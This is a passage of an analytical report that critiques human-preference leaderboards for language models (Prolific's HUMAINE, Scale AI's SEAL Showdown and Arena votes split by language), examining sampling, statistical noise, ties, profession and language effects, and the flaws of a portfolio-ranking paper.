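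The summary page for *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* on Prolific's website concludes that the leaderboard "reflects the population rather than the sample". That is too strong, because weighting corrects each group's share of the sample but not who within each group signs up for paid online tasks. A 70-year-old who signs up is probably more at ease with computers than most people of that age, and the 55+ band puts 56-year-olds together with 90-year-olds. Prolific also did not stratify by gender, education or income.

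Weighting also leaves small groups with little influence on the overall score. A group that makes up 5% of the population and has an adjustment of −0.15 lowers A's advantage by less than 0.01.

### The ranking and its date

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the top model. DeepSeek's V3 was second. Behind them, Mistral's magistral-medium and xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 3 were too close to separate, as were many models lower down.

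To get the 95.6%, the researchers generated many sets of skill scores consistent with the votes, weighted each set to the population and counted how often Gemini came first. The result is the estimated probability that Gemini had the highest weighted average, assuming the statistical model and the sample are sound. It doesn't measure how many people preferred Gemini or how large its lead was.

The models' rankings changed with the question. Grok 3 was second for task performance but eighth for both communication style and flow, while magistral-medium was second for flow and twelfth for trust. The researchers report in one passage that Gemini led on all five judgements, but in another that DeepSeek V3 led on communication style.

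This ranking is now out of date. Prolific first published results in September 2025, covering 27 models, and by December its *Product Updates* listed Gemini 3 Pro as the leader. In the June 2026 figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro had dropped to fifth of 51 models, behind three newer Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

*GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that the same four models still led on 10 July, when the leaderboard had 54 models. OpenAI's three new GPT-5.6 models entered at 27th, 36th and 38th, although they had done well on coding and security tests. Bhatia notes that fewer than 3% of HUMAINE conversations are requests for technical help. More than 2,000 people judged the new models within a day of their release, and people who take up a task that quickly are probably among the most active on the platform.

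Anyone choosing a model should use the live leaderboard and check which models it includes. In November 2026, the description on Prolific's *Leaderboards* still mentioned 27 models.

### Age and the order of the models

Age made the most difference to the rankings. On average, a model's rank in an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank. The figure was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

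Magistral-medium shows the pattern most clearly. It ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but among people aged 55 and over it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older people and ranked first with them in both countries.

A model can still lead in most groups while others change places below it. The launch article on Hugging Face says that Gemini 2.5 Pro led in nearly all groups and that the differences between groups were too small to change the top of the ranking. A company serving the general public in the US and UK could therefore have picked Gemini without studying its customers' ages. But a company with mostly young American customers had reason to consider magistral-medium, and one choosing between models in the middle of the ranking would have learned much less from the overall results.

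### Could the rank shifts be noise?

Ranks exaggerate small differences. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra was expected to win 49% of comparisons with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 50% with GPT-4.1 and 52% with Claude Opus 4.8. When models are this close, a change of one or two percentage points can move a model several places.

A single group has too few votes to measure such small changes. A group with 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons gives each model 130 to 190 on average, so each model's win rate has a margin of error of about ±7 or ±8 points. Bhatia considers even 1,100 comparisons enough only to place a new model in a tier, not at an exact rank.

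If eight models were equally good and each group ranked them at random, a model's rank in a group would differ from its overall rank by an average of 2.6 places. That is close to the 2.8 places reported for age, even though the groups in this example have no real difference in preferences.

But chance alone probably does not explain the age result. The strata were of similar size, so chance should have affected ethnicity and politics about as much as age, yet their shifts were only half as large. Partial pooling also shrinks adjustments that look like noise. However, it shrinks all the adjustments for a trait together, which complicates the comparison. When the estimated effect of ethnicity is smaller than that of age, pooling pulls the ethnic groups' rankings closer to the overall one, which widens the gap between ethnicity's 1.3 and age's 2.8.

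Magistral-medium fell in both countries, which is further evidence because different people voted in each. However, the researchers chose this example because it was striking. Age was still the largest source of disagreement in December 2025, but that analysis may have included many of the same votes.

The ordering of the three traits is therefore more believable than the figure of 2.8 places. A direct test would repeatedly shuffle the age labels among participants, refit the model each time and count how often the average shift reached 2.8. Prabhakaran and colleagues did something similar with DICES. Reporting the differences as win rates would also help, because a fall of eight places might mean a loss of two percentage points or fifteen.

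In its June 2026 follow-up, Prolific announced that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. That figure is for how much people wrote in their optional comments. A related test found almost no link between demographics and how people weighed the four qualities. Neither analysis measured which model people preferred, so neither contradicts the age finding. Prolific also makes the point raised earlier about DICES, that a slight tendency shared by a whole group can change the group's ranking even if it hardly helps to predict one person's vote.

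Individual votes were hard to predict. Prolific's software correctly predicted about 66% of them from the conversations, and adding a rater's profile or past judgements barely helped. Prolific has not yet asked people to repeat the same comparisons, so nobody knows how many of the wrong predictions are due to raters' stable tastes and how many to their inconsistency.

### Different ages, different conversations

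As in PRISM, participants chose their own topics, so the age groups may have judged the models on different tasks. This could produce a false disagreement. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of conversations about health and 45% of all others, among both young and old people. If 40% of older people's conversations and 10% of younger people's are about health, A wins 51% of older people's votes and 46.5% of younger people's. Older people appear to prefer A and younger people B, although both groups would make the same choice in the same conversation.

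Health was the most common topic in HUMAINE, at 12.9% of conversations, followed by sports, technology and cooking. GPT-4.1 sorted the conversations by topic and task, which would let Prolific compare age groups within each topic. The paper does not include this comparison, and the launch article lists this kind of analysis as future work. Outsiders would have to rely on GPT-4.1's labels because Prolific withholds the conversations to stop developers from tuning their models to them.

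### What a tie can mean

Participants called a tie 10% of the time on the overall winner, but 65% on trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally safe, or participants may have been unable to tell the difference. The launch article adds that the question may often not have applied. For example, asking two chatbots for a pasta recipe reveals little about their ethics.

Ties count as half a win, so if the people who choose a model split 60–40, the preferred model's win rate is 59% when 10% of votes are ties but only 53.5% when 65% are. A win rate near 50% on trust is therefore poor evidence that people trust two models equally. Prolific's researchers recommend testing trust with conversations designed to make it matter, such as requests for high-stakes advice.

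HUMAINE has no "both are bad" button, so a tie can also mean that both models failed. That was probably uncommon, since GPT-4.1 judged that 92.6% of conversations achieved their purpose. But GPT-4.1's standard may be lower than the participants'.

Older people called ties more often than younger people. The tie rate for the overall winner was 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 and 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. For task performance, the rates were 32% and 39%. The researchers suggest that older people find it harder to tell which model is more useful. However, the pairing algorithm ran separately for each stratum, so older people may have seen more evenly matched pairs. They may also have asked easier questions.

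The statistical model does not account for this difference, because it uses one tie parameter per judgement for all groups. This has little effect on the overall ranking. For a model that wins 60% of its non-tied votes, the extra ties lower the win rate by 0.3 percentage points.

### Combinations of traits

Adding up separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics assumes that age has the same effect in every ethnic and political group. If older Republicans liked a model and older Democrats disliked it, the two effects could cancel out, leaving an age adjustment of zero.

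To look for such combinations in the tie rates, the researchers compared the actual rate for each pair of traits with the rate predicted by adding the two traits' separate effects. Combinations accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation, with the lowest share for age and politics in the US and the highest for politics and ethnicity in the UK.

These percentages describe small differences. In the US, every combination was within 2.0 percentage points of the prediction. The smallest American combination had about 170 comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 2.4 points on a tie rate of 11%, so chance could easily produce gaps of that size. The largest British gap was 8.5 points, but some British groups were tiny. Only 26 comparisons came from Black supporters of Reform UK, which gives a standard error of about 6 points.

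More importantly, a tie rate does not measure which model people prefer. Two groups could both call ties 11% of the time and rank the models in opposite orders, so the test cannot show whether HUMAINE's additive model misses important disagreements between groups about how the AI models rank.

Prolific's researchers thought they had enough data, in theory, to model pairs of traits, with a median of 400 to 650 comparisons per combination, but they kept the additive model because it is simpler and its results are easier to interpret. They ruled out modelling all three traits at once because the median combination had only 105 comparisons across 28 models, or fewer than eight per model.

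### Two countries

HUMAINE's weights apply only to the US and the UK, and the researchers warn that culture may strongly affect preferences elsewhere. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* mentions additional participants from Asia-Pacific, the Middle East and North Africa, and Chinese expatriates, but the 22 groups in the core study are all American or British.

Preferences appear to differ even between the US and the UK. In the June 2026 data, DeepSeek's models and the flagship of Alibaba's Qwen family ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, on average across demographic groups. Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK. Prolific attributes this to Americans favouring substance and Britons favouring style. But the split is open to the same doubts as the age gap, because many of these models are close in strength and Americans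 and Britons may have asked about different things. If the split is real, a ranking weighted to both populations does not fully describe the preferences of either, and it is an even weaker guide to the preferences of people who use these models in Hindi or Portuguese.

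## Scale AI's Showdown: rankings by age, region and profession

HUMAINE covers two countries and pays people to compare models. In September 2025 Scale AI, which had supplied some of the labelers for InstructGPT, launched SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard that collects votes from people in many more countries while they use a chatbot for their own purposes. Readers could filter its rankings by the voters' country, language, age and education, and later by profession.

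### How Showdown collects votes

The voters are contributors to Outlier, Scale's platform for paid AI-training work. As a perk, they get a chat app with free access to models that would otherwise cost up to $200 a month, according to Outlier's *Introducing Playground*. They pick a model and talk to it about whatever they like, and now and then the app offers a comparison. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the steps:

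1. The user can skip the comparison before seeing any answers.
2. If the user accepts, the model already in the conversation and a second model answer the same message side by side, without names.
3. The user picks the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad". The last two count as ties.
4. The app reveals the names, suggests switching to the winner and continues the conversation from the winning answer.

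Scale describes participation as voluntary and unpaid, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). About 60% of participants voted three times or fewer, and those with fewer than 20 votes cast 95.3% of the total, so a few enthusiasts do not dominate the results.

In each comparison, one of the two models is one the user had already chosen, which could favour it. Scale's statistical model adjusts for the average advantage of already being in the conversation, but some groups may be more loyal to their usual model than others. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* post of November 2025 describes a test of whether the setting explained the surprisingly low ranking of GPT-5, OpenAI's reasoning model. Scale asked annotators to write prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with 12 other models. GPT-5 lost most of its decisive comparisons against 11 of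 them, so the interruptions probably did not cause its low ranking.

Showdown's scores also correct for the length of answers, their formatting and how long they take to load. At launch, these corrections moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. The corrected scores estimate how people would vote if the answers were alike in those respects. Customers will see the answers at their actual length, so the uncorrected ranking is also useful to a company that wants to know which model its customers would pick.

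### Many countries, but mostly young graduates

In *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, Gu (2025) promised "representative rankings from a global user base", with voters from over 100 countries who spoke 70 languages. The technical report published with the launch describes a narrower group. In it, 58.2% of users were aged 18 to 34 and 7.4% were 55 or over. English accounted for 64.8% of prompts. Neither Chinese nor Hindi was among the ten languages listed, so each made up at most about 1.2% of prompts.

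Scale AI also reports that 88.6% of users had a college degree, but this is too high because its "college" category includes students who have not finished. Its figure of 56.6% with an advanced or professional degree is also too high, because the "professional" category includes people with a bachelor's degree and a professional job. Still, only 5.1% of users had no education beyond high school.

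The number of countries in a pool measures its coverage. A pool with one voter from each of 100 countries would have excellent coverage but reveal almost nothing about any single country. To be representative, a pool also needs the right proportion of voters from each group, and those voters need to be typical of their group.

Showdown's coverage makes reweighting possible, but the method in Scale's report doesn't include it. Suppose 30% of a company's customers are 55 or over, and their win rate for some model is 10 points lower than other customers'. By the earlier distortion formula, Showdown's age mix would overstate the model's win rate among all the company's customers by 2.3 points.

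Weighting could correct the age mix, but every voter would still be someone who had signed up to train AI. Outlier describes its contributors as an "elite network" who train AI for OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Some of them may have supplied feedback for the models they now judge, in which case they are not independent of those models' training. They may also have picked up the standards of past assignments, such as rewarding caution or a particular format. People who train AI for pay are not typical users, and neither are the hobbyists on the leaderboards that Gu contrasts with Showdown.

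Outsiders cannot check these rankings, because Scale does not release the votes behind them. It also promises not to supply similar data until 60 days after collecting it. The aim is to stop developers from tuning their models to the leaderboard, which is a reasonable concern. But Scale sells data and access to experts, so, like Prolific, it benefits from a finding that groups differ.

### The differences announced at launch

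Gu reported differences by region, age and language without giving margins of error or numbers of votes. ChatGPT led in Europe. It tied with Claude for first on the other continents, and Gemini was also part of the tie in Africa and Oceania. ChatGPT led among people aged 30 to 50, tied with Claude among those aged 18 to 30, and tied with both Claude and Gemini among those over 50. Gemini did better with people who did not use English than with those who did.

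The regional pattern may mostly reflect the number of voters. Showdown ranks one model above another only if their confidence intervals do not overlap. Regions with fewer voters have wider intervals, so more models tie for first place.

The size of this effect can be estimated from the overall scores at launch. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat had 1113 points, Claude Opus 4.1 had 1094 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1060, each with a margin of about ±8. Suppose that people on every continent had the same preferences, matching these scores, and that each continent's share of votes equalled its share of users. Margins are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so they would be about ±27 in Africa and ±55 in Oceania. The last column of the table shows which models would then have come first.

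| Continent | Share of users | First place as announced | First place if preferences were identical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asia | 32.3% | ChatGPT, Claude | ChatGPT, Claude |
| North America | 25.0% | ChatGPT, Claude | ChatGPT, Claude |
| Europe | 20.4% | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, Claude |
| South America | 11.6% | ChatGPT, Claude | ChatGPT, Claude |
| Africa | 8.6% | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini |
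| Oceania | 2.1% | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini |

Only Europe differs. ChatGPT would need an advantage of about 36 points over Claude, instead of 19, to lead alone there, and that difference could easily arise by chance. The calculation is rough, and in Africa the intervals for ChatGPT and Gemini only just overlap. This does not prove that the continents agree, but the announced results are close to what one would expect if they did.

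People over 50 were also the smallest of the three age groups. But HUMAINE, which used different voters, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older people, so the age difference is more believable than the regional ones.

Scale reports results only for segments with at least 100 users. This minimum protects privacy, but a ranking based on 100 users can still be imprecise. If 100 people cast three votes each on 13 models, each model appears in about 46 comparisons, so its win rate has a margin of error of ±14 points.

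These rankings are now out of date. In May 2026, three versions of Claude Opus and a GPT-5.2 chat model shared first place, according to Scale Labs, the company's research arm. By October, Scale Labs no longer listed Showdown on its leaderboard page.

### Testing for differences between professions

*How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voters' jobs affect which models they prefer, using 108,176 comparisons from May 2024 to November 2025. A language model assigned each voter to one of 12 professional categories based on the most recent job title on their résumé.

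A résumé gives more detail than a survey checkbox, but people write their own résumés and may not update them. Gu and colleagues give no error rate for sorting raters into professions. If some nurses are randomly misclassified as lawyers, the professions will look more alike than they are.

The researchers then fitted two statistical models to the votes. The simpler one gives each AI model the same strength for all voters. The other lets the strengths vary by profession. Both correct for style. The likelihood ratio statistic measures how much better the second one fits:

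LR = 2 × (log-likelihood with professions − log-likelihood without)

The log-likelihood is higher when a statistical model gives a higher probability to the votes people actually cast. Adding professions always improves the fit, because the extra numbers can be fitted to random quirks in the data. Here there were 209 extra numbers, called degrees of freedom, which matches the 11 × 19 that 12 professions and 20 AI models would require with one of each as the reference point.

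If profession made no difference, the statistic would average about 209 and exceed 244 only 5% of the time. It was 392.62, and 304.65 when the researchers also controlled for the topic of the prompt. Both results are significant at the 0.1% level.

Significance does not mean that the professions differ by much, since 108,176 votes can reveal very small differences. Gu and colleagues give no effect size for this test, but their figures allow a rough estimate. When two models are nearly equal, a profession whose win rate differs from the pooled one by δ adds about 4δ² per vote to the statistic. The statistic exceeds 209 by about 184, so:

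δ ≈ √(184 / (4 × 108,176)) ≈ 0.02

A typical difference is therefore about two percentage points (14 Elo points), or about 1.5 percentage points with the control for topic. This is enough to reorder the models that ranked third to sixth at launch, which were within 10 points of each other, but it would rarely matter to someone choosing between a strong model and a weak one. The figure is an average over all professions and pairs of models, so a few differences could be much larger, but the test does not identify them.

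The test also seems to treat votes as independent, since Gu and colleagues mention no correction for repeated votes by one person. Showdown has fewer heavy voters than Arena, but someone who always chats with the same model will keep voting on that model. If such repetition inflated the statistic by 25%, the result with the control for topic would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The first result would stay significant up to an inflation of about 60%. A shuffling test like the one on DICES, with each person's votes kept together, would show how much repeated votes affect the results.

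Controlling for topic removed nearly half of the excess over 209, so part of the original effect came from people in different jobs asking about different things. The rest may have the same cause, because the topics are broad. In a separate set of 583,043 prompts, health professionals wrote 11% of all prompts about health, but 24% of those about treating severe psychiatric disorders and under 3% of those about sleep and fatigue. A control for "health" treats all of these as the same topic, so it doesn't fully solve the problem PRISM also faced, that raters choose their own questions.

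### Software engineers and coding

Gu and colleagues also looked at how software engineers and everyone else judged models in 32,535 comparisons about coding. All four Claude 4.5 models (Sonnet and Haiku, each with and without extended reasoning) had much higher Elo scores among the engineers. The researchers plot the scores but don't give the numbers in the text.

Both sets of scores use Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as a fixed reference point. If engineers disliked Llama more than other people did, every other model, including Claude, would score higher among engineers. It is fairer to compare engineers with everyone else on how far Claude leads its closest rivals.

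Gu and colleagues call the second group non-experts, but it includes data scientists, IT staff and other engineers, many of whom write code for a living. The difference between the groups is therefore probably smaller than it would be if the second group were all beginners. The two groups also write prompts about different tasks. Software engineers and data and IT specialists wrote half of the prompts about managing large server systems, but only 22% of those about spreadsheets.

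Arena makes a similar comparison, though it identifies expertise from the prompt instead of the person. LMArena, the company that runs Arena, introduced a leaderboard for expert-level prompts in November 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 on the general ranking and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1465. On expert prompts, Claude scored 1545 and Grok 1440. Claude's expected win rate against Grok therefore rises from 49% on the general ranking to 65% on expert prompts.

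That change is far larger than the typical difference between professions on Showdown, though LMArena chose this pair because the contrast was striking. It shows that difficult questions can separate models that otherwise seem equal, but not that experts judge answers differently, because LMArena classifies people as experts by how difficult their question is, not by their background.

### When experts should count for more

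Experts' votes deserve extra weight when an answer can be wrong in ways that other people will not notice. Suppose model X gives correct medical advice and model Y gives friendlier advice with a dangerous error in the dose. Doctors prefer X 90% of the time, but other people miss the error and prefer X only 30% of the time. If 11% of the voters are doctors, X's win rate is 0.11 × 90% + 0.89 × 30% ≈ 37%, so Y wins. Weighting the groups by their shares of the population would not help, because doctors are a small minority there too.

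Doctors can check the dose, but they may be worse than patients at judging other qualities, such as whether patients understood the advice and would follow it. An evaluator could ask doctors about accuracy and patients about clarity, then require a model to do well on both. That way, the evaluator wouldn't have to decide how many patients' votes one doctor's vote is worth.

A rater's job title is also a poor guide to which of their votes are expert. Only 34.5% of the factual questions that health professionals asked in Scale's app were about health. A surgeon's vote on a travel itinerary should get no extra weight, so an evaluator should match expertise to each prompt instead of treating every vote from a profession as expert.

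If the product is for professionals, the evaluator can recruit them as raters. Ai2, an AI research institute, did this with SciArena, where researchers compared answers to questions about the scientific literature. SciArena collected only 3,919 votes from 1,693 users, so separate rankings for chemists and historians would be very imprecise.

Evaluators can also test whether the experts they recruit deserve the extra weight. They could plant errors in some answers, show the same answers to experts and non-experts, and count how many errors each group catches. If the experts catch no more than the non-experts, their votes on accuracy should count the same.

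## Arena votes split by language

Scale AI knows its voters' countries and professions but does not release their votes. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, has released many of its votes but no information about the voters' age, country or occupation. Researchers who want to know whether Arena's ranking holds for different populations have therefore used the language of the prompt as the closest substitute in the data.

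### Who votes on Arena

LMArena's *FAQ* invites everyone to vote. In *$100M in eight months*, LMArena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports that by mid-2026 the site had more than 10 million visitors a month and 82 million votes in total. He compares Arena to a democracy and calls voting "the mechanism that allows us to represent people". Unlike an election, though, Arena has no register of voters against which to check who is missing. LMArena also argues that unpaid votes are high-quality because they come from genuine interest. That interest may make voters more careful, but people who are interested in comparing chatbots are unusual.

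The pool of voters also changes. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into blind comparisons, which brought in people who had come to use a chatbot rather than judge one. It started counting these votes in May and noted that they involve longer, harder prompts and more coding.

The public data used to include a little more information about voters. The release from LMSYS (2023), the research group that then ran the site, included an anonymous user number, and the log that Chen and colleagues studied has a code derived from the voter's network address. The July 2025 release has only a number for each session (LMArena, 2025). About 30% of its votes come from later in a session, and one session produced at least 118 votes. Analysts can link votes within a session but cannot tell whether the same person came back the next day.

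Slightly more than half of the recent prompts in that release were in English. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, more than half of active ChatGPT users mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Arena's vote counts for other languages are not proportional to their numbers of speakers either. In December 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) based its French ranking on 51,497 votes, while LMArena had 423,561 votes for Russian, although French has at least as many speakers.

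### What the language of a prompt leaves out

Splitting Arena votes by language puts English prompts from Lagos, Delhi and Dallas in one group and Spanish prompts from Madrid and Mexico City in another. A programmer in São Paulo who asks about code in English and about dinner in Portuguese is counted in two groups. The split also doesn't show voters' age, politics or education. HUMAINE found its largest differences between age groups, and researchers could not look for those in Arena's data.

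Some of the language labels are doubtful. The 116 languages in the 2025 release include Latin, Volapük and Klingon. Some users may have written in these languages for fun, but language-detection software also makes mistakes, especially with short prompts.

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analyzed Arena votes by language. They used 89,193 votes from the 2025 release that named a winner, along with 19,375 ties, covering 52 models. They conclude that Arena's single ranking hides several groups of voters who agree among themselves but disagree with the other groups. In support, they argue that most votes cancel out, that leading models change rank from one language to another, and that five rankings can explain nearly all the votes.

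### Votes that cancel

Two votes cancel if they compare the same pair of models and pick opposite winners. If A beats B in 60 votes out of 100, B's 40 wins cancel 40 of A's, so 80 of the 100 votes cancel:

share cancelled = 2 × (votes for the less popular model) / (all decisive votes on the pair)

The share is nearly two thirds in the paper's summary but 72.28% in the main text. The 72.28% figure is the better one to use because Moondra and colleagues define it exactly. It means that the more popular model in a pair won 64% of the votes on average, which may be the source of "nearly two thirds".

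A high share of cancelled votes does not show that groups disagree. The 60–40 split, like any win rate, could come from two camps with fixed preferences or from like-minded people who each prefer A's answer on six prompts out of ten. In both cases, 80% of the votes cancel. If two models are equally good, all the votes should cancel except for a small imbalance due to chance, even if every voter has the same taste.

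So the cancelled share mostly measures how close the models are. Judging by the 20 scores Moondra and colleagues print, two models picked at random from their overall ranking are about 75 Elo points apart. That gap implies a split of roughly 61–39, with nearly 80% of votes cancelling, a larger share than they found. Because there are only about 67 decisive votes per possible pair, chance makes some pairs look lopsided, which lowers the cancelled share. Conflict between groups would also pull the overall scores together, so this calculation does not rule out such conflict.

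The way Arena picks opponents also adds to the cancelling. Chiang and colleagues explain that the site pairs similar models more often because those comparisons are the most uncertain. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge this but say it does not explain why languages differ.

Telling the two apart requires repeated judgements by the same people. The 2025 release does not link people across sessions, but the older log partly does. It contains 11,642 votes in which the same voter code was used to judge the same pair of fixed models more than a month apart. Chen and colleagues used these votes to study rising standards. Researchers could also use them to check whether people who once preferred the less popular model still do.

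### Is a 50-point lead almost nothing?

Moondra and colleagues also call Arena's top 50 models statistically indistinguishable. In early May 2026 the first-ranked model was 50 points ahead of the fiftieth. They equate that lead with a 53% chance of winning, but the Elo formula gives 57%.

The error comes from a conversion table that uses e (about 2.718) where the Elo formula uses 10. The paper's own results show that 10 is correct. Its overall ranking runs from 867 to 1144 points, a range of 277. If e were right, the best model would have only a 67% chance of beating the worst, and no model could have a higher chance against another. Yet the paper reports that the ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance in 10.3% of votes.

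A 57% win rate is a modest advantage, but 400 votes between the two models would be enough to distinguish it from 50%.

Arena's single score per model makes a new version look too similar to the old one, even if all voters have the same tastes. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry scores predicted. They suggest that people comparing near-copies concentrate on the few details that differ.

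### Rankings built on 50 votes

The changes in rank look like more direct evidence of disagreement. Moondra and colleagues examined the five models ranked highest overall: three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3. When they ranked models separately for each language family, each of the five was on average 5 to 14 places away from its overall rank. Grok 4 ranked last of 52 models for the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic, Hausa and Somali.

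Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025, so it was available for only the last 17 of the 100 days the data release covers. If 2% of the decisive votes were in Afro-Asiatic languages, the average model took part in about 70 of those votes. Grok 4 may have taken part in 10 or 20, even though Arena shows new models more often. With 15 votes, the margin of error on a win rate is about ±25 percentage points, so a good model could easily finish last.

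Arena's own language rankings use many more votes but are also imprecise. In the French ranking from December 2025, the top model scored 1,518 points with a margin of ±33, and any of the top 20 models could plausibly have been first. LMArena published another French ranking six days later without its correction for style. The new leader had only 179 votes and a margin of ±47. The Russian leader had 1,562 votes and a margin of ±16, and was probably among the top four.

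Moondra and colleagues ranked the models separately for every language, language family and combination of language and task that had at least 50 votes. With 50 votes and 52 models, each model takes part in fewer than two comparisons on average. A computer can then find an order that puts the winner above the loser in almost every vote, even if the voters chose at random. The resulting ranking is overfitted, meaning that it fits the votes used to build it but is useless for predicting the next one.

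One footnote gives an example. In Italian creative writing, one version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 beat a model from Amazon. Nobody compared either of the first two models with either of the last two. The Bradley–Terry fit still ranked all four, with Llama first, o3 second and GPT-4.1 mini last.

Overfitting also produces extreme scores. If a model wins every vote in a group, a higher score always fits the data better, so the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit has no finite solution and the software stops at some very large number. Moondra and colleagues report that grouping by language widens the range of scores by two orders of magnitude, which they interpret as strong agreement within languages. Widening the overall range of 277 points a hundredfold would give 27,700 points and put the best model's odds against the worst at about 10^69 to 1, which no feasible number of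 votes could establish.

The paper compares the language groups with random groups of votes, which had a much narrower range of scores, but it does not give the size of the random groups. A random group of 50 votes will have more extreme scores than one of 5,000, so the comparison means little unless the random groups match the language groups in size. The paper also reports almost no relationship between the size of a language and how well the overall ranking did in it, but this does not test whether the small languages' own rankings are overfitted.

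The predictions have the same weakness, because Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the votes used to build it. A small group's ranking will always do well on such a test. They could have set aside a fifth of the votes in each language, built the rankings from the rest, and checked which ranking better predicted the held-out votes. Bakshi and colleagues tested their own correction this way on Arena votes, so the method is practical. Partial pooling, as in HUMAINE, would also help with the smallest languages.

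### How five rankings can cover 96% of the votes

Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the single ranking with a portfolio, a small set of rankings chosen so that most votes agree with at least one of them. They say a ranking covers a vote if it gave the model that won a high enough chance of winning. The result they emphasise uses a threshold of 65%, which requires the winner to be at least 108 Elo points ahead in that ranking. The overall ranking then covers 21% of the decisive votes, and a portfolio of five rankings covers more than 96%.

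They chose the five from 389 candidates, made up of the overall ranking and 388 rankings for particular groups. One of their methods is a greedy algorithm, which takes the best available choice at each step:

1. Pick the ranking that covers the most votes.
2. Set those votes aside.
3. Pick the ranking that covers the most of the remaining votes.
4. Repeat until the portfolio covers the target share, here 95%.

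For example, suppose that among ten votes, ranking X covers votes 1 to 6, Y covers 5 to 8, and Z covers 7 to 10. The algorithm picks X first. It then picks Z, which adds four votes, over Y, which adds two. This greedy method does not always find the smallest portfolio, but there is a mathematical limit on how much larger its portfolio can be. The researchers also used a slower optimisation method, which sometimes found a smaller portfolio.

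The algorithm is sound, but coverage is a poor measure of whether a ranking is right. Suppose everyone has the same tastes and prefers A's answer to B's on 60% of prompts. At the 65% threshold, coverage comes out as follows:

| Rankings in the portfolio | Votes covered |
| --- | --- |
| One that gives A a 60% chance | 0% |
| One that gives A a 99% chance | 60% |
| One that gives A a 99% chance and one that gives B a 99% chance | 100% |

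Two overconfident forecasts that contradict each other cover every vote, even though the only correct forecast covers none. The same applies to 52 models, where any ranking with wide gaps between the models, combined with its exact reverse, covers every possible vote.

A random ranking with wide enough gaps between models has a 50% chance of placing the winner of any given vote above the loser, so it covers about half of the votes, more than twice as many as Arena's overall ranking. Five random rankings would cover 1 − (1/2)^5, or 96.9%. Moondra and colleagues report about the same coverage, 96%, so their result is no evidence of five real groups of voters.

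The five rankings that the greedy method picked are also an odd choice to represent Arena's users. They come from prompts in Thai, Dutch (creativity), Japanese (mathematics), Arabic (coding), and Romanian (specialist knowledge). None comes from English prompts, which make up about half the total. When the researchers raised the threshold from 65% to 70%, only the Thai ranking and the Arabic coding ranking remained. The method probably picked these rankings because they came from small groups and so had extreme scores.

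To show that the groups are real, the researchers would have to use only new votes and assign each one to a ranking before seeing which model won. They could easily do this by the prompt's language, with votes on Thai prompts going to the Thai ranking and votes on Romanian prompts to the Romanian one.

Moondra and colleagues also chose portfolios of the AI models themselves. Six models chosen by their optimisation method cover 39% of votes at a stricter threshold, while the top six in the overall ranking cover 21%. Because each vote compares only two models, they had to guess each voter's opinion of the other 50 from the rankings that fit that vote. The two percentages also don't seem to be measured the same way, since Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first on both lists but by itself covers 16% of votes on one and 11% on the other.

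Still, the idea behind the portfolio is sensible. Three of the top five models were versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and someone who dislikes one will probably dislike the others. A company that wants to offer its users a choice should pick models that differ, not simply the highest-ranked ones. Other researchers have used Arena votes to set the probabilities for lotteries that assign each user a model at random.

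### Different tastes or a weaker command of the language?

If a larger study confirmed that Grok 4 does badly in Arabic, the reason might be that Arabic speakers want something different from an answer, such as more formality or detail. Or they might want the same things as everyone else, and Grok 4 might write clumsy Arabic. Only the first would be a difference in preferences between populations. If the problem were clumsy Arabic, English speakers who could read Arabic would vote the same way.

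Moondra and colleagues describe their results as differences of opinion, but votes sorted by language cannot separate the two explanations. They also left out the "both are bad" votes. Those votes might have shown whether models in general serve Arabic speakers poorly, but not whether the language or the content was the cause.

As with the groups in PRISM and HUMAINE, people who write in different languages may ask for different things. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that prompts in this release almost never recur across pairs of models, so researchers cannot compare how users of different languages voted on the same request. Moondra and colleagues partly addressed this by also grouping votes by task, but categories such as "creative writing" are as broad as the topics in the Showdown study.

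Testing bilingual raters would better show whether a language split comes from the models or the voters. Suppose model A wins 60% of English votes against model B but only 40% of Arabic votes. Researchers could show people fluent in both languages answers to the same requests, some in English and some in Arabic. If these raters prefer A 60% of the time in English and 40% of the time in Arabic, the difference probably comes from how well the models write Arabic. If they prefer A only 40% of the time in both languages, their tastes probably differ from those of other English-language voters. They should also score fluency separately from content, because people may expect a more formal tone in one language than in the other. Bilingual people are often better educated than their neighbours, so researchers would learn more about the models than about Arabic speakers in general.

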